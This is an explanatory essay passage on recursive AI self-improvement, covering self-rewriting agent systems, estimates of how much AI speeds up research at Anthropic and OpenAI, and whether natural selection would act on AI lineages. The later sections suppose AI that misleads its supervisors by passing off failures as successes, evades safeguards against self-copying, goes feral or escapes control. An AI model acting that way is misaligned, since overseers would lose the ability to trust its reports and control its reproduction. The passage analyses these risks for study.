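*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to these systems, tries to make the edits proposed in step 2 of the cycle better informed. In earlier systems, each edit usually responded to one agent's failure on one task, which could easily be bad luck. The new system uses controlled comparisons to isolate the effects that agents pass on, and bases its edits on those. It is named after Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of heredity by crossing pea plants and comparing their offspring.

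### Letting the improver rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite themselves, but they can't change the procedure that turns a failed task into a suggestion for improvement, which people wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the whole program, including itself.

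Researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences accepted papers and on writing reward functions, which specify what a simulated robot should learn. Scores rose from 0 to 71% on new papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on a new robot task. When the original meta agent made every change, the scores were 0 on the papers and 0.21 on the robot task. Without an archive, they were 0 and 0.12.

The starting agent scored 0 on papers because it answered in the wrong format. The answer is only "accept" or "reject", so random guesses in the right format should score far better, and some of the gain therefore comes just from learning the format. The researchers also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, and it scored 59% and 0.35, which isn't significantly worse. So the system's own improver did about as well as one that people had adapted.

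The researchers tested the improver more directly by moving it to a new subject. They froze meta agents that had developed on papers and robots, and gave each one 50 attempts to build a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The typical best program scored 63%, while the original meta agent's best scored 0. Transferring only the meta agent worked nearly as well (62%), but transferring only the task agent gave 10%. Part of the difference arose because the starting program again had the wrong answer format, which the evolved meta agents could fix and the original usually couldn't. The result is still good evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving programs.

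It is much weaker evidence that the improvements compound. The transferred agents had a head start, but after both groups went on rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 64% and the original agents 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

The meta agents had added ways to track scores and keep notes. In one set of notes, they recorded that one version judged papers too harshly while another was better balanced but less accurate, and they planned to combine the strengths of both. A later version overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In the notes, the agents identified the mistake, proposed stricter rules and set a target of 62–64%. They were reasoning about how to improve and predicting the result, which goes well beyond what a mutation can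 do. The system still needed tests, because an earlier plan had sounded sensible but made things worse.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Weights, scoring function | The best new version each round |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Weights, tests, choice of parents, the diagnosis procedure | Every agent that can still edit code |
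| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Weights, tests, the rule for choosing parents | A tree of agents, judged by their descendants |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Weights during a run, scoring function | Promising programs |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Weights, tests, choice of parents in the main experiments | An archive of agents |

Other systems change themselves while they work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which inspects its own code, measures its performance and patches itself as it runs. Live-SWE-Agent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, develops its own tools while solving software problems. These systems are more like a person learning on the job than a population evolving. The language model's weights usually stay fixed, except in SIA, which both edits its scaffold and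 trains its model further.

### Is all thinking a kind of selection?

Design may itself depend on selection. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention". This requires ways to produce variations, select among them, and preserve the ones that pass. In his account, a person thinking through a problem tries out ideas in the mind and drops those that fail, which is quicker and safer than trying them in the world. By "blind", Campbell meant that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, not that all ideas are equally likely.

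The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a similar account in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He describes minds as a series of increasingly effective ways to generate and test options. An animal that can test an action in its head first may survive a bad idea that would have killed a simpler animal. Dennett calls a product of selection that speeds up later design a "crane". He counts foresight as a crane, so he sees no need for a separate power of design.

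One objection is that human guesses aren't blind. When a car won't start, a mechanic first checks likely causes, such as the battery. Similarly, o1 suggests a better editing tool after reading that an agent struggled to edit a file.

Campbell's answer was that such shortcuts contain knowledge gained through earlier trial and error. The mechanic, or somebody who taught the mechanic, once had to find out that batteries fail. Language models learned from text by people who had already tried many things, so their suggestions draw on the results.

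Campbell's answer may explain where the direction came from, but it doesn't make the present guess blind. A mechanic whose guesses are right one time in three needs about three tries, while someone whose random guesses are right one time in a thousand needs about a thousand, however the mechanic gained that knowledge. His answer also makes the theory hard to test, since Campbell could credit any good guess to some earlier round of selection.

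His theory is more useful as a description of the choices that reasoning can't settle. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits were far from random, yet almost half of them produced an agent that could no longer edit code. The language model narrowed the range of changes worth trying, but only testing could identify the good ones within that range. Human engineers are often in the same position. The systems differ from natural selection mainly in how much knowledge shapes a variant before it is tested, and that can change as language models improve.

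### Does it matter that nobody fully understands the weights?

All of this concerns code that people and language models can read. The weights come from another kind of search, gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Gradient descent fits neither design nor selection well. Selection produces a range of candidates and rejects most of them, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction that should reduce the network's error. In a network with a billion weights, a small step in that direction lowers the error about 40,000 times as much, on average, as an equally small step in a random direction, even if we reverse every random step that would raise the error. But gradient descent also produces a working network without anyone choosing how that network works. It responds to the slope at the current point and can't make the network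 worse now as part of a plan to improve it later.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand what each piece of its code was for. A language model can partly understand its scaffold this way, but not its weights, because they don't come with an explanation and researchers understand only parts of what trained networks do. The objection is that the system is therefore least able to redesign the part that does most of its thinking.

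A system can improve the way it trains its successor without understanding the weights that result. Plant breeders raised crop yields for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. AI researchers work similarly. They change the training data or the network's architecture, train small models with and without the change, and compare the results. An AI could do the same. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini was easier, because it only had to make a known calculation run faster.

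This reply seems right, so opacity doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, though it would change the process. An AI that improves its successors by training and testing them can reason about the training method, but it has to find out by experiment what each method produces. Its tests might miss a side effect that an AI that understood the weights could have predicted, such as a skill getting worse. Each experiment also requires training a network, which can take far more computing than testing a new scaffold.

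A better understanding of neural networks could allow AI programs to rely more on design and less on selection when they rewrite other AI programs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues deliberately changed the internal workings of a small language model by transplanting attention patterns into it, and got most of the improvement they were looking for. But the patterns came from a later stage of the same training run, so gradient descent had already found them.

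## How far does AI now drive the improvement of AI?

Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds are mostly research experiments, but AI companies also use AI for the much bigger job of building the next model. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some leading companies and running many of the experiments, while people still chose what to work on and supplied most of the important ideas. Much of the evidence is secret, but the best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

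### How much of the work does AI do?

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be slightly too low because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

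AI can write most of a company's code with people still involved. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field.

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training. They do show how quickly models have improved at a task when someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure success.

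OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish tasks by themselves. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement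 may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Anthropic estimated in its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but a model may be a poor judge of whether another version of itself led the work.

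### Who has the ideas?

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

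In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a convenient score by giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a success rate. Still, the contrast suggests that agents can search effectively for a high score and yet fail to produce research that an expert accepts.

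Anthropic tested judgement more directly by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

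OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections, and people may underrate a tool's part in their own ideas, but OpenAI promotes its agents and had little reason to understate their contribution.

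### Why a share of the code is not a share of the progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent writing code. An AI now writes the code ten times as fast, but it also produces more code, so reviewing takes twice as long. The last column shows what happens if the AI also halves the time spent choosing and interpreting experiments, and halves the number of experiments by picking better ones.

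| Step | Without AI | AI speeds up coding | AI also improves the choice of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Reviewing code | 10 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Running experiments | 40 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| Choosing and interpreting | 20 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Total | 100 days | 83 days | 53 days |
| Speed-up | – | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |

In the middle column, the AI could be writing nearly all the code while the project goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 80 days, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. Most of the remaining gain in this example comes from better judgement about experiments, where the evidence that AI helps is weakest.

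The share of code written by AI can also understate its contribution. If an agent makes training 20% cheaper by changing ten lines of a million-line program, it has made a real advance but written almost none of the code.

Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review became a new constraint, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

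OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. From May to October, agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. But on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for the period since late 2024 as 14 points a year, so OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher. The two figures come from different versions of the index, and OpenAI's period includes months before agent use took off, so AI may have sped up recent progress by more than 17%.

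Staff surveys produce much larger numbers. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up in exchange for every technical employee getting four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings.

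OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is also a guess by the people involved, but the question is more revealing because they had to compare agents with something they would miss.

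### Has progress become faster?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It saw scores for unreleased models and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall conclusion that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

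METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working autonomously.

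If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2).

Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that the index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth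 in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also says METR treated informal staff polls, in which employees put their speed-up as high as 12-fold, as very weak evidence.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

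Naam's main argument is that agents are unreliable. He calculates that they reach an 80% success rate only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. This is a strong reason not to assume that agents could take over whole projects, but they can save time even when they often fail. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and a person needs 15 minutes to check the result. Trying the agent first saves 1.1 hours on average. Naam's conclusion about autonomy and METR's about speed could therefore both be right.

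Anthropic's position has changed as newer models arrived. Its warning threshold, as Rodriguez describes it, is the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic's public report said the effect was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling that Anthropic could attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

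These judgements conflict less than they seem to. If progress sped up by a factor of 2 in total and AI contributed a factor of 1.7, the pace of progress would have doubled, but not because of AI alone. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is also much larger than the difference between the two figures.

A doubling also doesn't show that the gains compound. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's software became four times as capable in the year when AI's contribution grew from nothing to a factor of 1.7. Each doubling of capability would then have made research about 30% faster. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the growth model's measure of returns to research, r, would have to exceed about 2.6. That is more than twice Davidson and Houlden's middle value. Sustained acceleration would be more likely if later models sped up the slow steps, or if higher revenue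 bought more chips.

### Where this falls on Yudkowsky's scale

The evidence best fits the third stage of Yudkowsky's scale from programmer-driven to AI-driven improvement. At this stage, AI does much of the work, but people's creativity still drives the progress. The companies are well past the second stage, since AI now noticeably speeds up their projects.

There are some signs of the fourth stage, in which AI and programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement. Claude designed its own experiments in the supervision project, and Codex contributed to ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

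METR's estimate fits the third stage imperfectly. If removing AI would cut Anthropic's pace of progress from 2 to 1.2, AI already matters a great deal to that pace, but much of what it speeds up is testing people's ideas. The company is probably short of parity by Cotra's milestones, since removing all the people would almost certainly slow progress by more than the 40% lost by removing AI. It is harder to say whether its AI systems could keep any research going alone, but agents that fail most four-hour tasks would struggle to run a laboratory.

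### What is the "self"?

If the self is a single model, recursive self-improvement has barely begun, because a model's own weights usually don't change while it helps to build its successor. An experimental method called Self-Rewriting comes closer. Huxiu reports that a model with 27 billion weights used it to edit its own weights directly, improving over eight rounds and gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. But the method either didn't help smaller models or damaged them, and nobody has shown that a model can train itself this way in general.

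A line of models is a better candidate for the "self" in self-improvement. Claude writes code that helps to produce later versions of Claude, so improvements in one version can help with the next. But people supply most of the ideas and decide which results to keep, so calling the line of models the self would leave out much of what improves the models.

That leaves the company, with its staff, models and computers. The engineer K. Eric Drexler describes something similar in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which divides AI development into tasks such as gathering data, designing networks, training them and testing the results. Separate AI systems can take over more and more of these tasks, and the better AI they produce can improve the tools for the next round. The technology then improves recursively, even though no single agent rewrites itself or tries to.

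AI improvement doesn't always depend heavily on one model. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted the use of Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, the computing that researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. They used 17% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Computing isn't the same as progress, and Astra may have been the most useful model to work on. But the researchers could carry on with other models, as we would expect from Drexler's account.

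His account fits less well in another respect, because he emphasised many specialised services, whereas companies now use general agents for tasks as different as fixing servers and analysing experiments. Those agents often run on models closely related to the ones they help to improve, so the tool and the product are becoming harder to separate.

The current evidence therefore best fits the view that the self being improved is a company of people and machines. If the gains turn out to compound, recursive self-improvement under this definition may already have begun, in the "prosaic" sense Jack Clark described. If models could choose the research and judge the results as well as people do, the company could remove its researchers without stopping the loop, and the self would then be the line of models.

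## Would natural selection still act on AI that designs its successors?

Natural selection would still act on AI systems that design their successors, as long as several lines of AI compete and some leave more descendants than others. Design changes where new variants come from, but those variants can still spread at different rates. People disagree much more about which traits would spread and whether they would be dangerous.

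### What counts as an AI's offspring?

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection can apply to AI models as well as to bacteria.

| Condition | Bacteria | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Cells carry different mutations | Models differ in their weights, code, skills and behaviour |
| Heredity | A dividing cell copies its DNA | A successor reuses code, training data, weights or methods |
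| Differential reproduction | Some cells divide faster | Some models run on more chips or have more successors |

Of the conditions for natural selection, heredity is the one that looks least like biology in AI. A developer who trains a new model from scratch copies none of the old weights, but usually reuses much of the training program and data. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough for selection, which needs only some resemblance between generations. Designs can also spread when competitors imitate them, as when Microsoft replaced its browser Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

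Leaving more copies can mean having more copies running now or more successors later, and successors matter more over many generations. A popular model might run on a million chips for a year and then leave no successors because its developer switches to another design. A research model that few people use might supply the training method for every later model.

### Reproduction with directed variation

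If a single AI overwrites its own code, there is no population for selection to act on. A model that helps design a successor is more like a parent, because the old model still exists and both can run at once. It might help design several successors, which could compete with one another and with other companies' models. Unlike a biological parent, the model can change the design for a reason. Building successors is therefore closer to reproduction with directed variation than to an individual rewriting itself.

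The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts a standard model of biological evolution to this case. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible. In his model, programs design their descendants, which may be very different from them, and the possible designs form a branching tree. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness. To find how much of a design there will be in the next generation, the model adds up this product for all the possible parents:

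amount of the parent × the parent's fitness × chance that the parent produces this design.

Suppose programs A and B start with one unit of computing power each. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 2. After five generations, A's line still has 3 units, while B's has 32. Selection has favoured the program that was better at designing successors, even though its line had less computing power at first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the same principle when it evaluates coding agents by how well their descendants perform.

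Progress isn't guaranteed in Harris's model. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, selection has nothing better to favour. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve good designs while other programs produce new ones. Developers do something similar when they store an old model's weights in case the new one is worse. Harris's model leaves out much of real AI development, including merging code from different lineages.

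### Would competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that selection would favour AI systems that are bad for people. His argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens efforts to make AI safe.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

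He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in other birds' nests is selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents goals and rules. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they make more money and other companies copy them. Companies that insist on checking every decision fall behind. Eventually AI agents develop new AI agents, and people lose much of their influence over the next generation. One careful developer can't prevent this by building an altruistic AI if less altruistic ones outcompete it.

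Suppose that 1% of agents have the weaker rule, that it makes them 5% more profitable, and that companies expand each type in proportion to its profits. After about 94 rounds of expansion, half of all agents would have the weaker rule. But if fines and lost contracts cut those agents' earnings by an average of 10%, they would be less profitable than the others and become rarer.

Premise 2 therefore doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. Which traits spread depends on what customers, companies and governments reward.

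### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument, starting with a minimal definition that also covers deliberate breeding and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

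Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became obedient. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and current AI systems fit that definition. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop lethal AI in the same way, though that danger would be intended.

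They also argue that competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The comparison works when failures are obvious and hurt the seller, as with plane crashes, but an AI agent that misleads its supervisors may look like an excellent product.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the inner workings of AI are hard to understand, but argue that early plant breeders had the same problem with plants and still succeeded, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous. People could reject a poisonous potato once somebody fell ill, but an AI that has learned to look harmless could pass its tests and become the basis for the next generation.

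One objection to the argument that AI would hide selfish aims to survive selection is that such an AI must already have selfish aims, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. This is a fair reply to the idea of deliberate scheming, but selection could favour deception that no AI planned. Suppose people judge models and give them computing power in proportion to their scores. One model earns 8 points for useful work. Another earns 7 points for useful work and 3 more for making some of its failures look like successes. If their descendants keep these traits, the misleading model's line grows 25% faster per generation, and after 20 generations it is about 87 times as large as the other.

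Harris proves a general version of this result. If usefulness and deception both add to fitness and vary independently, then, under the same conditions as before, selection pushes both towards their highest reachable levels. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. AI systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. Catching deception and penalising it heavily enough would also make it a disadvantage.

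### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

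Boudry and Friederich's reply is strongest in a breeder scenario where the breeders want safe AI and can recognise it, while Hendrycks's argument is strongest in an ecosystem. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

Feral AI could still use directed variation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might predict what it needs to copy itself, then find and add suitable code. Bacteria similarly acquire antibiotic resistance genes from other lineages, but they can't predict which genes they will need.

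Müller and his colleagues also see a danger in breeding AI. Farmers bred animals to be easier to manage, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. AI may not even need great intelligence to do this. They give the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects (Magyar Nemzet, *Magyar kutatók szerint hamarosan megjelenhet az evolúcióra képes mesterséges intelligencia*, 2026).

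Imperfect attempts to stop AI from copying itself could make matters worse by favouring programs that evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose every program makes 20 copies and then stops running. A safeguard deletes 99% of ordinary copies, but only 90% of the copies of a rare variant. Each round, the number of ordinary programs falls by 80%, while the number of variants doubles. The safeguard would seem to work well until the variant became common. According to Qubit's *Szathmáry Eörs* (2026), the researchers therefore want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction.

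Boudry answered them in July. His reply is titled "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability. The "not yet" leaves room for agreement, since both sides think the situation would change if humans lost control over AI's reproduction.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that the make-up of an AI population wouldn't change immediately if people lost control of it. AI systems could behave well for some time even if selection had begun to favour systems that didn't.

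### Could a designer keep its goals fixed?

Selection can change a population's goals only if those goals vary. If an AI passed on exactly the same goals through every redesign, the goals of its own successors would not vary.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argues that most AI systems would try to preserve their goals, because an AI would use its present goals to judge any proposed change to them. He imagines an AI that loves books and considers a change that would make it enjoy burning them. The AI would reject the change because the result would be terrible by its present goals. He allows some exceptions. For example, an AI might adopt a desire for revenge if showing this desire to an opponent would prevent an attack.

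An AI that wants to preserve its goals in its successors may still fail. One obstacle for a Gödel machine is Löb's theorem, which makes it hard to trust a successor's proofs in general. A trained network's goals, if it has any, aren't stored in a separate file that a designer could copy, so an AI would have to test its successor and learn what it could from the weights. Small risks would also add up, as in the earlier example of a 100-step research project. Even if each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they would probably change at some point in 100 redesigns.

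Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is more hopeful. AI systems don't have to age or die, error correction can protect their data, and people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted. These measures protect an existing system well against accidental damage. They help less with a successor, which is meant to differ from its predecessor, because somebody must still work out whether its goals have changed too.

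Selection between lines of AIs would continue even if each AI passed on its goals perfectly. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. The first reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while the second spends some of its earnings on protecting people and grows by 9%. If both keep their goals for 500 years, the first will be about 96 times as large as the second. An AI would escape this kind of selection only if it had no competitors, or if rules stopped its competitors from growing at its expense.

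### Can anyone choose the outcome?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom worried that competition could favour beings without much of what people value, such as humour, play and perhaps even consciousness. He argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change which traits help their carriers to spread. This might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton, such as a democratic world government, could tax or restrict the kinds of being that would otherwise take over.

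Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory, and farming spread across the world without anyone choosing it for humanity.

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states or other powers, or defences so good that communities could ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and an 80% chance of no strong defence if both are missing. The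 minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but on this reasoning, dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one of the three will exist.

Competition doesn't always eliminate less competitive practices quickly. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for competition to spread the practices best suited to each stage.

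The same could be true of self-improving AI. In the earlier example, bacterial mutants with a 1% advantage took 462 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. If AI designers replaced the whole design every ten generations, an advantage that small would hardly matter. Selection could become more important later, once improvement slowed and the same designs competed for longer.

Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases, and ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to blind evolution when it could plan its own development. This is a good reason to expect an AI to design its variants deliberately, but planning its own development doesn't give it control over how others develop. Early farmers could plan too, but none of them could plan the result of competition between farming societies and hunter-gatherers.

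*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a model in which design and selection operate together. It compares populations that inherit fixed behaviour, populations that also pass on what they learn, and AI agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the AI agents adapt fastest. But if their test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only leads them to that behaviour sooner.

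Selection among lines can eventually correct the mistake. In each generation of the model, one of two actions succeeds for everybody, and those that chose the other leave no offspring. Suppose action A succeeds 70% of the time. A line that always chose A would die out the first time it failed, so the fastest growth in the long run comes from having 70% of the line choose A. If p is the chance that A succeeds and f is the share that chooses it, the average loss in growth per generation is

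p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If a faulty test led one line to settle at 50%, the loss would be about 0.082. A line with the right test that started at the same size would typically be ten times as large after about 28 generations. If the faulty test led to 65% instead, this would take about 409 generations. The AI agents in both lines design and test their own variants, but selection still determines which line becomes common.

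## Are humans a transitional stage between evolution and designed intelligence?

Humans are the first species on Earth able to build other intelligences. It doesn't follow that designed minds will take over from us, and still less that they should. People who describe humanity as a stage between evolution and design often combine three claims:

1. The historical claim is that humans were the first species able to build intelligence.
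2. The predictive claim is that designed minds will become the main source of new designs.
3. The moral claim is that humans should accept or welcome this.

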